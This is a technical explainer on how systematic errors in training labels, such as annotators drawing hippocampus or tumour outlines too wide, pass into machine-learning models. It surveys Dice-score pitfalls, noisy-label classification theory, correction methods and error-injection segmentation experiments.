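# Do models inherit systematic errors from their labels, and can synthetic training data prevent it?

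## Labels, ground truth and systematic error

Most machine-learning systems that classify, score or outline things learned from labelled examples. A person or a program had marked a photograph as showing a cyclist, a comment as toxic or a patch of a scan as tumour, and training adjusted the model until its output matched those labels. Some of the labels are wrong. Systematic errors, which lean in one direction, are troublesome because they do not cancel out over a large dataset. The two questions are whether the trained model reproduces these errors and whether computer-generated training data can keep them out.

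Suppose a hospital wants a program that outlines the hippocampus on magnetic resonance (MRI) scans. The hippocampus is a small, curved brain structure that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. Ten annotators outline it by hand on a few hundred scans, and all ten draw slightly outside its edge. Will a model trained on those outlines make the same error? Would it help to train the model instead on artificial scans generated from the outlines, so that each image matches its outline exactly?

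A *label* is the answer attached to a training example, such as a class, a score or an outline. *Ground truth* means the labels that people treat as correct in training or testing, whether or not they are. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, trace the phrase to remote sensing, where it could mean a measurement taken at ground level rather than an interpretation of data gathered from afar. In machine learning, ground truth labels are very often interpretations themselves. *Reference labels* are the labels a tester scores a model's predictions against. They frequently come from the same annotators as the training labels, in which case they share their errors. *Automatic labels* are software outputs that people use as ground truth.

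Every label depends on a *label definition*, the rule or procedure that decides an example's label. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) includes one for rating how specific a student's study goal is. "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0. A goal of preparing for this Friday's tutorial by reading "all the materials" scores 1, and one that names the five assigned articles scores 2. A stricter definition would change some of the 2s to 1s, even if nobody had made a mistake in applying either definition.

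The distinction between random and systematic error comes from metrology, the science of measurement. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the field's vocabulary, defines random error as the component of measurement error that varies unpredictably across repeated measurements; its average is generally assumed to be zero. It defines systematic error as the component that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner". Similarly, a *random label error* has no consistent direction and tends to cancel out over many examples, while a *systematic label error*, or annotation bias, recurs in the same direction for similar examples.

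Suppose the hippocampus in one scan has a true volume of 3,000 mm³, and five annotators outline it at 2,900, 2,970, 2,980, 3,050 and 3,100 mm³. Each volume is wrong, but their mean is exactly 3,000 mm³. If all five drew slightly outside the edge, adding 300 mm³ to each outline, the mean would be 3,300 mm³, and adding a hundred more annotators with the same training would not correct it. In general, if labels share a systematic error *b* and have independent random errors with standard deviation σ, the average of *n* labels has an expected squared error of *b*² + σ²/*n*. Collecting more labels reduces σ²/*n* but not *b*².

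The five annotators agree equally well in both versions of the example, so their agreement is no evidence that they are right. *Multimodality imaging with CT, MR and FDG-PET for radiotherapy target volume delineation* likewise notes that more consistent outlines of throat tumours are not necessarily better ones.

### Segmentation and the Dice score

Outlining the hippocampus is an instance of *segmentation*, the task of assigning every pixel of an image, or every voxel (a pixel's three-dimensional counterpart) of a scan, to a structure. The usual measure of success is the *Dice score*, the overlap between two outlines A and B:

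Dice = 2|A∩B| / (|A| + |B|)

Here |A| is the number of voxels in outline A, and |A∩B| is the number in both outlines. The score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines, and many papers multiply it by 100. *Two Independent Teachers are Better Role Model* (2023) gives this form for brain segmentation. *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (2025) writes the same quantity as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of voxels the model correctly includes, FP the number it wrongly includes, and FN the number it wrongly leaves out.

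Take a structure of 1,000 voxels. An outline that contains all of it plus 200 voxels of the surrounding tissue scores 2 × 1,000 / (1,200 + 1,000) = 0.91. Quite different outlines reach the same figure:

| Outline | Its volume (voxels) | Voxels shared with the structure | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too large all round | 1,200 | 1,000 | 0.91 |
| Too small all round | 833 | 833 | 0.91 |
| Right size, wrong place | 1,000 | 909 | 0.91 |

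A score of 0.91 alone does not show whether the model makes the structure too large, makes it too small or puts it in the wrong place, because the formula adds false positives and false negatives together with equal weight. Finding the direction of the error requires a second measurement, such as the difference in volume.

Dice also penalises leaving voxels out more than adding the same number. Adding 200 voxels to the structure costs 0.09, as above, but leaving out 200 costs 0.11. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) advises against Dice where over- and undersegmentation should count equally, and *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) lists the unequal treatment among the pitfalls of segmentation metrics. The same habit of drawing boundaries too wide also lowers Dice much more on a small structure. A surplus rim one voxel thick reduces Dice to 0.73 around a cube 10 voxels wide, but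 only to 0.90 around a cube 30 voxels wide. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) examined 138 biomedical imaging competitions and found that in 24% of them the choice of metrics was based on common practice.

Dice compares a prediction with the reference labels, even where those labels differ from the true anatomy. If the reference outline also holds 1,200 voxels, a model that copies the annotators' error exactly scores 1.00, while one that finds the true edge scores 0.91.

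### How systematic errors get into labels

Written guidelines can set the direction of labelling errors before labelling begins. Högberg and colleagues recount that the compilers of a widely used mushroom dataset labelled mushrooms of unknown edibility "poisonous", and users of the data can no longer tell which ones those were.

Drawing tools and the images on the screen also affect labels. A digital brush that fills every voxel it touches will enlarge every outline. In *An Inter-observer Study to Determine Radiotherapy Planning Target Volumes*, tumour outlines for 20 patients with recurrent gynaecological cancer averaged 15% smaller when drawn on MRI alone than when drawn on MRI and computed tomography (CT) together.

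Automatic labels repeat the errors of the software that makes them, as happens with the putamen, a structure deep in the brain. *Hippocampal volume asymmetry in Alzheimer disease* tabulates a comparison in which the brain-scan program FreeSurfer gave a mean right hippocampal volume of 3,628 mm³ in 41 healthy people, against 3,406 mm³ by manual outlining in the same people. Automatic extraction from text also produces errors. In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026) used a language model to collect measurements from physics papers and found 30 of 112 accepted values defective in an audit.

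Labels can also record a proxy for what the model is meant to predict. For example, developers might train a health-risk model on the cost of patients' care instead of how ill the patients are.

Annotators' own habits and stereotypes can also introduce systematic error into labels. In *Uncovering labeler bias in machine learning annotation tasks*, Haliburton, Leusmann and colleagues (2024) showed passport-style photographs of 56 people to 98 labellers, drawn equally from seven ethnic groups and both sexes. Each labeller saw 14 of the faces, guessed each person's income on a scale from low to high, and rated how warm, competent, competitive and high in status the person seemed. Because a face doesn't reveal income, the labellers had to rely on impressions. Their income guesses correlated strongly with perceived status (0.78) and less strongly with perceived competence (0.53).

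The ethnicity of the person in the picture had a larger effect on the guesses than the ethnicity of the labeller (partial eta squared, a measure of effect size, was 0.27 against 0.14). The researchers found no significant evidence that labellers from different groups responded differently to the portraits' ethnicity. As far as the experiment could detect, labellers of every background shared the same tendencies, so a more diverse pool would not have averaged them out. The analysis compares the guesses with one another, not with the incomes that the people in the photographs had reported, so it does not measure how wrong the guesses were. With only four photographs for each combination of ethnicity and sex, some of the differences may also be due to those particular faces.

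Haliburton and colleagues then gave 210 crowd workers a task with little room for stereotypes, drawing boxes around cyclists, pedestrians and vehicles in ten street scenes. Accuracy again varied with the labeller's ethnicity, though the effect was smaller (0.08), and the researchers warn against reading it as a general ranking of groups. They measured accuracy by intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. This measure converts directly into Dice and, like Dice, does not distinguish boxes that are too large from boxes that are too small. The result therefore shows that some groups drew less accurate boxes, but not whether anyone consistently drew them too large. The researchers did not train a model on either set of labels.

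### Labelling as measurement

A formal account of such habits comes from Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, who adapt the error models of psychology and survey research. They write the label that annotator *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* as

Y_ijt = μ_j + ε_ijt, where ε_ijt = β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

The true label is μ_j, and β_j is the difficulty of the item, such as a blurred scan that can mislead everyone who looks at it. An annotator's stable tendencies, such as always drawing outlines too wide, go into ρ_i, and temporary causes such as fatigue go into σ_ijt. Where labels are classes rather than quantities, the sum sets the probability that the annotator gets the class right. Asking more people averages out σ_ijt, but it averages out ρ_i only if their tendencies point in different directions, which they will not if everyone learned to outline from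 the same instructor.

Nobody observes μ_j, so when Chew and colleagues fit the version of the model with a single truth per item, they use the annotators' consensus as that truth. Any error that all annotators share then counts as correct. In the hippocampus example, the method could identify one annotator who draws wider than the rest, but it would miss the error if every annotator drew too wide by the same amount.

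For other tasks, the assumption of a single truth is doubtful. In a variant of the model, each annotator has their own truth, μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij, where δ_ij is a stable difference in how annotator *i* understands item *j*. For example, two people may disagree for years about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive, with each giving the same answer every time.

Chew and colleagues propose a test of which variant fits. They used 500 sentence pairs for which four annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from the other and explained why. Two months later, the same annotators reviewed the pooled answers and explanations without knowing who had written them. If the task has one shared truth, whether annotators accept what they review should depend mostly on the item, since hard items confuse everybody. If people hold different truths, it should depend more on who is judging whom.

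The estimated spread, on the model's log-odds scale, was 0.97 between items, 1.08 between judges and 0.48 between pairings of labeller and judge. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of receiving a label that differed from the consensus, yet annotators were less likely to reject their own labels on those items. From these results, Chew and colleagues conclude that the task fits individual truths better. The margin is narrow, because items vary almost as much as judges do, and four people are very few for estimating a spread. Chew and colleagues also concede that two annotators may keep agreeing because they picked up the same shortcut.

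### Competing definitions and independent measurements

Högberg and colleagues go further, arguing that every ground truth is a human construction and that people could have made a different one for the same task. One of their examples is a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types with 74% accuracy. When its developers assigned the same pixels to 5 broader classes and retrained it, accuracy rose to 92%. Which set of labels is right depends on what the map is for. A planner choosing a landing site may need all 14 types, or 5 may be enough.

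Hippocampus labels have the same problem on a small scale. The analysts in *Differential hippocampal shapes in posterior cortical atrophy patients* followed a protocol close to a published standard, the Harmonized Hippocampal Protocol, but left out a strip of white matter near the tail of the hippocampus and some small ridges on its head. A model trained on their outlines and scored against the standard would seem to draw the hippocampus too small, even though the analysts had made no mistake. In such cases, "bias" can only mean departure from a stated intention. This usage is compatible with metrology, where the reference value for a systematic error may be either a true value or a conventional one, according to JCGM. The hospital's labels can therefore be biased relative to the published standard if the hospital has said it wants that standard, but "bias" has no clear meaning if it hasn't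 said what it wants.

Högberg and colleagues consider the objection that labels are simply the best available record of natural facts, and reply that different choices in the labelling process would have produced different labels. That is true, but it does not make all the choices equally good. Sometimes the labels can be compared with a second measurement that does not depend on the annotators' outlines, to see which labels are closer to it.

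Such a check is possible when surgeons remove a tumour after it has been scanned. Ligtenberg, Schakel and colleagues (2018), in *Target Volume Delineation Using Diffusion-weighted Imaging for MR-guided Radiotherapy*, compared a radiation oncologist's outlines of three tumours of the larynx with the tumour that a pathologist found in the sliced tissue. Two outlines were far too large, at 21.6 mL for a tumour of 10.9 mL and 13.5 mL for one of 7.9 mL. The third had almost exactly the right volume, 12.5 mL against 12.3 mL, but contained only 73% of the tumour. Three patients is a small sample, but *Multimodality imaging with CT, MR and FDG-PET for radiotherapy target volume delineation* describes two further series, of nine and ten patients, in which the tumour in the specimen was again smaller than on any single type of scan, and no type of scan covered all of it.

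In the prostate, the error is in the opposite direction. *Accuracy of tumor segmentation from multi-parametric prostate MRI and 18F-choline PET/CT* reports that, in nine patients, three sets of outlines underestimated the tumour volume measured in tissue by an average of 79%, 80% and 58%. In *Evaluating deep learning and radiologist performance in volumetric prostate cancer analysis*, Yilmaz, Harmon and colleagues (2024) studied 108 patients and found a much smaller gap for an experienced radiologist, whose median volume was 2.1 mL, compared with 2.3 mL on the tissue slides. A model trained on experts' outlines gave a median between 0.7 and 1.2 mL, depending on the confidence threshold for marking a voxel as tumour.

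Much of the model's shortfall probably has causes other than error inherited from its teachers, although the direction fits. The shortfall is several times the radiologist's, it changes with the confidence threshold, and in a few patients the model missed the cancer altogether. Yilmaz and colleagues also chose to multiply the tissue volumes by 1.15 to allow for shrinkage of the specimen. Without that factor, the tissue median would be 2.0 mL. The model's outlines would still be far too small, but the radiologist's would be slightly too large, so the direction of the radiologist's small error remains uncertain even with this independent measurement.

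Synthetic training data seem to avoid systematic label errors, because the label comes first and a program then makes an example to fit it. For instance, an outline of the hippocampus that is too large for the real scan is correct for an image generated from that outline. A *rule-based generator* follows explicit rules to make an example from a chosen label, as a renderer does when it draws a street scene from a list of objects. A *learned generator*, such as a diffusion model or a language model, is trained on existing data and can pick up errors from them.

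## What a model learns from wrong labels

Training pushes a model's answers towards its labels, whether the labels are right or wrong, but the model rarely reproduces each label. It gives one answer for each kind of input, so when similar inputs have different labels, its answer is a compromise between them. The compromise depends on the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. The first results below describe an ideal model that can fit any pattern and has unlimited data, and real networks fall short of it in important ways.

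### Labels that are quantities

*Noise2Noise* (Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues, 2018) starts with the example of estimating a room's temperature from several unreliable measurements. The estimate with the smallest average squared distance from the measurements is their mean, and the one with the smallest average absolute distance is their median. A network trained on squared error solves the same problem separately for every input, so its ideal output is the mean of the labels that such inputs receive.

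Write the label of input *x* as

ỹ = f(x) + b(x) + ε

where f(x) is the true value, b(x) is the systematic error for inputs like *x*, and ε is a random error with mean zero at every *x*. If the model outputs g(x), its expected squared error at *x* is

E[(g(x) − ỹ)²] = (g(x) − f(x) − b(x))² + Var(ε)

The model cannot change Var(ε). The other term reaches zero when g(x) = f(x) + b(x), so the ideal model reproduces all of the systematic error and none of the random error. If the annotators' outlines of the hippocampus are 300 mm³ too large, a model that learns volumes from them will overestimate by 300 mm³. The model also learns errors that vary with *x*, such as an excess of 10% or one that occurs only on blurred scans.

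For any loss that the mean minimises, corrupting the labels leaves the best predictor unchanged on every possible dataset if and only if the errors this adds average to zero for every true value. *Optimal Unbiased Randomizers for Regression with Label Differential Privacy*, a 2023 paper on adding noise to labels for privacy, proves this.

Lehtinen and colleagues tested both parts of this claim on photographs. They trained one network to remove grain using clean pictures as targets, and another using grainy ones. The two scored almost the same on a standard measure of image quality, at 31.63 and 31.61 decibels. In another experiment, they replaced random pixels with random colours, whose average is grey, and a network trained to minimise squared error produced pictures shifted towards grey.

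Changing the loss removed much of that drift. Absolute error, which finds the median, worked as long as fewer than half the pixels were corrupt. A loss that approximates the most common value showed little bias even when 90% were corrupt. The choice of loss can also matter when annotators disagree. If six of them measure a hippocampus at 3,000 mm³ and four at 3,500 mm³, the mean is 3,200 mm³ but the median is 3,000 mm³. If all ten wrongly measure 3,500 mm³, changing the loss doesn't help.

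Random errors can also become systematic when a scale has an end. Lehtinen and colleagues give the example of overexposed pixels. The camera records every value above its maximum as the maximum, so the mean is too low. Similarly, annotators who rate harmless comments on a scale starting at 0 can only err upwards.

### Labels that are classes

A class label cannot be slightly too large. It is right or wrong, so the theory describes it with probabilities. For two classes, 1 (positive) and 0 (negative), let

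- η(x) be the probability that an input *x* is truly positive,
- ρ1(x) be the probability that a true positive with input *x* gets the label 0,
- ρ0(x) be the probability that a true negative with input *x* gets the label 1.

A positive label comes either from a true positive that the annotator caught or from a true negative that the annotator got wrong. The probability of a positive label is therefore

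η̃(x) = (1 − ρ1(x)) η(x) + ρ0(x) (1 − η(x))

*Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) and *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) both start from this formula. An ideal model trained on squared error, or on cross-entropy (the usual loss for classifiers), outputs η̃(x) instead of η(x). Developers commonly turn that probability into a decision by predicting "positive" when it is at least one half.

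If annotators flip both classes at the same rate ρ everywhere, the formula simplifies to

η̃(x) − ½ = (1 − 2ρ)(η(x) − ½)

If ρ is below one half, the factor 1 − 2ρ is positive, so η̃(x) is on the same side of one half as η(x). The best classifier for the wrong labels is then also the best for the true ones. With 30% of labels flipped, an input that is positive with probability 0.9 gets a positive label with probability 0.66, so the decision stays the same. But the probability is wrong, and a doctor who reads the model's output as a patient's risk would see 66% when the true risk is 90%.

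Flipped labels also raise the amount of data a learner needs. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) explains a classic result of Angluin and Laird. When every label has the same probability ρ of being flipped, the ranking of candidate classifiers stays the same, but the differences between them shrink to 1 − 2ρ times their original size. The number of examples that guarantees a good choice grows as 1/(1 − 2ρ)². A learner needs about 6 times as many examples as with clean labels when 30% are wrong, and 100 times as many when 45% are.

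With more than two classes, the best classifier can stay the same even when most labels are wrong. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) prove in *Label Noise* that with ten classes, it stays the same with almost 90% of labels wrong, provided the errors are spread evenly over the nine other classes. The right class then still gets more labels than any single wrong one. If the errors favour any class, the best classifier changes for some data.

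### Errors that depend on the input

Annotators mislabel some examples more often than others. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a statistical test on Clothing1M, a large dataset of real-world labels. The test rejected the hypothesis that the dataset's label errors are independent of the image.

Some of these uneven errors are harmless too. Menon and colleagues prove that the best classifier stays the same when the error rate varies from input to input, provided that at each input the rate is the same for both classes and below one half. For example, a blurred scan could have a 40% chance of being mislabeled and a sharp one a 2% chance.

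That guarantee covers only decisions made at a probability threshold of one half. A screening clinic might refer everyone whose risk of cancer exceeds 10%. Menon and colleagues show that if labels for input x are wrong at a rate of f(x), a true probability above *t* corresponds to a probability of a positive label above t + f(x)(1 − 2t). The clinic's threshold on the model's output should then be 14% for scans that are mislabeled 5% of the time and 34% for scans that are mislabeled 30% of the time. The clinic cannot set these thresholds without knowing f(x).

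Cannings and colleagues allow the two error rates to differ. Their condition for an unchanged best classifier is that, at practically every input where η(x) is not exactly one half, ρ0(x) + ρ1(x) < 1 and

(ρ1(x) − ρ0(x)) / [(2η(x) − 1)(1 − ρ0(x) − ρ1(x))] < 1

Where the two rates are equal, the left side is zero and the result of Menon and colleagues follows. For a certain positive, η(x) = 1, the condition reduces to ρ1(x) < ½, so the model still learns the right answer if annotators mislabel fewer than half of such cases. The limit is much lower when the input is ambiguous. If η(x) = 0.6 and annotators never mislabel a negative, the model will answer "negative" once they mislabel just over one sixth of the positives. Under slightly stricter bounds, Cannings and colleagues also prove that any classifier close to the best at predicting the noisy labels is close to the best at predicting the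 true ones, so the result extends to learners that are only close to optimal.

The condition explains much about how models learn outlines, because a segmentation model classifies every voxel. If three of ten annotators habitually include a voxel that is clearly just outside the hippocampus, the ideal model still excludes it, but if all ten include it, as in the hospital example, so does the model. Where the edge is blurred and a voxel could belong to either side, even a small shared bias can move the predicted boundary. Annotators' habits concern these ambiguous voxels, so segmentation is unlikely to benefit much from models' tolerance of label errors in clear cases.

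### One rule that repairs and amplifies

The majority rule can make one group's labels better and another's worse. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 patients whose scans plainly show a disease. The annotators miss 20% of the cases in A and 60% in B, and make no errors on healthy patients. For the 200 patients with the disease, η(x) = 1, so the formula gives η̃(x) = 0.8 in A and 0.4 in B.

| | Group A | Group B |
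|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 100 |
| Cases the annotators marked | 80 | 40 |
| Sum of the ideal model's probabilities | 80 | 40 |
| Cases the ideal model finds at a threshold of one half | 100 | 0 |

The probabilities match the annotators' error rates exactly. Applying the threshold then removes all 20 errors in A and adds 40 in B, so the gap between the groups grows from 40 patients to 100.

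As with Dice, scoring against the same annotators' labels would hide the damage. In group B, a model that finds no one matches 60 of the 100 labels, while a model that finds everyone matches only 40.

*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) calls such unequal error rates target variable bias, and says epidemiologists call them differential outcome misclassification. Hiding the group from the model can help, depending on each group's share of the sick patients. If nothing in the scan reveals the group either, the sick patients form a single pool in which 60% have positive labels, and the model detects all 200. But if group B supplied four of every five sick patients, only 48% of the pool would have positive labels, and the model would detect none in either group.

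### What limits inheritance

Hiding the group can work because a model can learn an error only to the extent that the input predicts it. In the regression formula, b(x) is the average error among inputs that look like *x*. Suppose that half of the annotators draw the hippocampus 300 mm³ too large and the other half draw it correctly. If scans are assigned to annotators at random, nothing in a scan indicates who outlined it, and the model overestimates every volume by 150 mm³. If the annotators who draw it too large all work at one hospital, whose scanner produces a recognisable grain, the model can learn to add 300 mm³ for that hospital's scans and nothing for the rest. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) warns of a related case, in which amateur annotators choose which images to label.

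To inherit an error, a model must also be flexible enough to reproduce it. If annotators overestimate the size of only the large hippocampi, and the model can only add one constant to all its estimates, it will spread the excess over all the scans, including those the annotators measured correctly. Limited flexibility therefore changes the error but doesn't necessarily reduce it.

The choice of learning method can make otherwise harmless label errors harmful. Cannings and colleagues studied linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that describes each class by a bell curve of the same shape and draws a straight boundary between them. In their simulation, one class made up 10% of the data, and they flipped 30% of all labels at random. As the data grew, two more flexible methods approached the best possible error rate of 7.0%, but linear discriminant analysis did not. Their formula gives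 it a limiting error rate of 8.6%. This is only 1.6 percentage points above the best possible rate, but the boundary has moved so far that the method recognises only 16% of the rare class, compared with 46% after training on clean labels.

The remaining limit is the amount of data, since a majority vote needs several labels. This limit is easy to calculate for the nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a vote among the *k* training examples most similar to the new one. The table gives the share of clear cases the classifier would miss in the two groups above if all *k* neighbours were sick patients from the same group.

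| Labels in the vote (*k*) | Missed in group A | Missed in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 5 | 6% | 68% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 85% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 100% |

With one label per case, the classifier copies the annotators. As more labels are added to the vote, results improve for A but worsen for B, so gathering more labels from the same annotators would harm the patients in B, whom they already serve worst.

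### Networks that memorise

Large neural networks can fit every training label, including the random mistakes, and then behave more like the first row of the table than the last. The ideal results show which predictions the data best support, while memorisation depends on the network and on how long it trains. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) identifies rare kinds of input as especially difficult, because they have too few correct labels to outweigh a mistake, and suggests collecting several labels for each of them.

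Zhu and colleagues compared memorising and averaging on CIFAR, a standard collection of small photographs. When they trained ResNet-50, a common image network, from end to end, its accuracy fell as the share of wrong labels rose. They then trained only a simple linear classifier, using features from networks that had not seen these labels. Its accuracy barely changed as they flipped more labels at random.

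The simple classifier also did well with real human mistakes. It reached 95.7% accuracy when trained on the worst set of human labels for CIFAR-10, 40% of which are wrong, compared with 98.7% when trained on labels combined from several people. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a wrong class is the most likely label for at most about 4% of the pictures. A learner that averages labels can recover the correct class for the rest. The strongest features came from DINOv2, a model pretrained on other images, so some of the accuracy may come from that pretraining rather than the labels.

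Reducing memorisation helps with random errors, but a shared error, such as the annotators' wide outlines, needs a different remedy because a model that averaged its labels perfectly would still learn it. Experiments are needed to show how closely real segmentation networks follow such outlines.

### Correcting for known error rates

If somebody knows the systematic error, removing it is simple. For quantities, subtract b(x) from the prediction. For classes, Menon and colleagues invert the formula:

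η(x) = (η̃(x) − ρ0(x)) / (1 − ρ0(x) − ρ1(x))

Equivalently, one can keep the model unchanged and move its threshold from ½ to ½ + (ρ0(x) − ρ1(x))/2. In the example, the new threshold is 0.4 for group A and 0.2 for group B. The model's outputs, 0.8 for group A and 0.4 for group B, are both above these thresholds, so it identifies all 200 patients.

Another method corrects the loss during training. Natarajan and colleagues proposed it in 2013, and *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness* (2016) restates it with a misprinted sign. Let ℓ1 be the loss a prediction would incur if the label were 1, and ℓ0 the loss if it were 0. For error rates that do not vary with the input, training uses

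- [(1 − ρ0) ℓ1 − ρ1 ℓ0] / (1 − ρ0 − ρ1) for an example labelled 1,
- [(1 − ρ1) ℓ0 − ρ0 ℓ1] / (1 − ρ0 − ρ1) for an example labelled 0.

In group B, each positive label then contributes 2.5ℓ1 − 1.5ℓ0 and each negative label contributes ℓ0. Of the sick patients, 40% have a positive label and 60% a negative one, so their average loss is 0.4(2.5ℓ1 − 1.5ℓ0) + 0.6ℓ0 = ℓ1, the same as with correct labels.

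In group B, the correction divides by 0.4, which multiplies any inaccuracy in the estimate of η̃(x) by 2.5. This multiplier grows without limit as the sum of the two error rates approaches 1. Correcting with the wrong error rates also creates a new bias. For example, if developers applied group B's threshold of 0.2 to group A as well, the model would call patients in A sick when their true probability of disease was only 25%.

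### When nobody knows the error rates

When labels are quantities, they give only the sum of the true value f(x) and the systematic error b(x). A hippocampus of 3,000 mm³ drawn 300 mm³ too large gets the same label as one of 3,300 mm³ drawn correctly. Adding any amount to f(x) and subtracting the same amount from b(x) leaves the fit to the data unchanged.

Classification is no more promising, even though each label is either right or wrong. *Bayes Classifier Cannot Be Learned from Noisy Responses with Unknown Noise Rates* (Bakshi and Maity, 2023) shows that when the error rates are unknown, the data determine the best classifier only when there are exactly two classes and they are equally common. This is true even under favorable assumptions. The theorem assumes that the error rates depend only on the true class and not on the input, that the true share of each class is fixed in advance,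 and that the labels remain informative, which for two classes means that the error rates ρ0 and ρ1 add up to less than 1.

The same labels can fit more than one explanation of which comments are toxic. Suppose a third of the comments on a website are heated, and moderators label 40% of the heated comments and 10% of the calm ones toxic. One explanation is that every label is correct. Another is that 60% of the heated comments and none of the calm ones are toxic, but the moderators miss 40% of toxic comments and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones. They would then label 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4 of the heated comments and 0.1 of the calm ones toxic, which matches the observed rates. Under both explanations, 20% of all comments are toxic. But the best classifier would pass heated comments under the first explanation and flag them under the second, and more labels from the same moderators would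 not show which explanation is right.

The unknown rates cancel out in the exceptional case, where half of all inputs are truly positive. The correct threshold for η̃(x) is then the share of examples with a positive label, which can be counted directly. In a simulation by Bakshi and Maity, a method based on this idea matched training on the true labels once it had 2,500 examples. When they made 35% of the inputs positive instead, a gap remained even in large samples. They add that a user cannot tell from noisy labels alone whether the classes are balanced, and so needs another source for this information.

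The theorem is weaker than it looks for three or more equally common classes, because the proof by Bakshi and Maity then compares two explanations that differ by swapping the identities of three classes. In at least one of these explanations, annotators give some class a wrong name more often than its right one. Assuming that annotators use the right name most often for every class would rule out that explanation, and this part of the proof does not show whether the ambiguity would remain. The two-class example does not need such a swap, because its moderators are right more often than wrong about both kinds of comment.

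If errors depend on the input, anchor points may no longer reveal the error rates. Anchor points are inputs whose true class is certain. The share of certain positives labeled negative gives ρ1, and the share of certain negatives labeled positive gives ρ0, but these rates help only if they also apply to other inputs. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) gives a counterexample with three inputs: a certain positive, a certain negative and a doubtful case that annotators label positive half the time. That could mean that two thirds of such cases are positive and annotators miss a quarter of the positives, or that one third are positive and annotators wrongly label a quarter of the negatives as positive. The anchor points would have the same labels in both situations, so they can't be used to tell which is true.

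Im and Grigas use this construction to show that any method's avoidable error is at least ρ/16 in the worst case, where ρ is the largest permitted sum of the two error rates. More labels do not lower this minimum. Im and Grigas also show that ordinary training, with no correction, has a worst-case error proportional to ρ. More elaborate methods can therefore improve substantially on ordinary training only by assuming something about the errors or by using other information.

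Researchers have tried many such assumptions. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) assumes that biased labels are as close to the true labels as their amount of bias allows, and uses this to weight the training examples. *MIND* (2026) treats the errors at each input as a mixture of a few basic patterns and assumes that regions of the network's internal representation can serve as anchors. Either assumption may hold for a particular dataset, but researchers cannot confirm it from the labels that need correcting, and if it is false, the correction can make the model less accurate.

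Checking some of the labels is more dependable. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (Zhu, Zhang and Ren, 2026) combines a large set of automatically labelled chest X-rays with a small set whose labels experts have verified. The small set has both kinds of label, so the method uses it to estimate the error rates, and it uses the large set to estimate η̃(x). It then shifts the threshold as above, but relabels only the X-rays that clear it by a safety margin, because error rates estimated from a small set are imprecise. For X-rays near the threshold, it either asks experts for more labels or assigns provisional ones that preserve the uncertainty. The method assumes the experts are correct. If they make some of the same errors as the automated process, the estimated error rates will be too low and the shared errors will remain.

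## Experiments that put known errors into labels

To measure how much of a label error a model inherits, researchers need to know the right answers, and datasets with naturally occurring errors seldom include them. Researchers therefore often take labels that experts have checked, add an error to the training labels and leave the test labels unchanged. They then know the direction, size and frequency of the error, and can score the model against the original labels. They can also confine the error to one group, as Parikh, Frank and colleagues did in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) by shrinking outlines in photographs of women but not of men.

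The original labels may contain errors of their own. These affect every model in the comparison, so the difference between models still mostly reflects the added error.

### Warped, shifted and cropped tumours

In *Label noise in segmentation networks*, Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021) made an early comparison of random and systematic errors. They used 7,729 MRI slices with brain tumours and 8,475 without. In some runs they warped each tumour outline at random by moving the nine points of a 3 × 3 grid laid over it. In others they shifted every outline by the same number of pixels, or cut part of each tumour out of its outline.

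They trained four networks on the altered outlines and repeated each experiment three times. One network learned only from the outlines. Two others also had a task that needed no outlines, either reconstructing the scan or matching a running average of the network's own earlier versions. The fourth, GenSeg, also learned to turn a scan with a tumour into one without a tumour, and vice versa.

| Error in the training outlines | Loss of Dice, relative to the same network trained on the original outlines |
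|---|---|
| Random warp, typical movement 2 pixels | None measurable |
| Random warp, typical movement 20 pixels | 4–6% |
| Constant shift of 5 pixels | About 10% |
| Constant shift of 30 pixels | About 53% in three networks, 27% in GenSeg |
| Left half of every tumour removed | 5–8% |
| Random rectangle removed, always a large one | Less than for the left half |
| Random rectangle removed, of any size | None |

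The losses from shifting are about what we would expect if three of the networks had copied the shift exactly. For a circular tumour 70 pixels across, moving the outline by 30 pixels lowers Dice by 53%, and moving it by 5 pixels lowers it by 9%. Real tumours vary in size and shape, and 70 pixels is the width that fits the measured loss at 30 pixels, but it also comes close to fitting the one at 5 pixels. GenSeg did no better than the others at 5 pixels. Its advantage at 30 pixels probably comes from its second task, finding tumours from the scans alone.

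The left-half error had much less effect. A network that copied it exactly would outline only the right half of each tumour and score 2 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67, a loss of one third. The actual loss was 5–8%, so the networks filled in most of the missing half.

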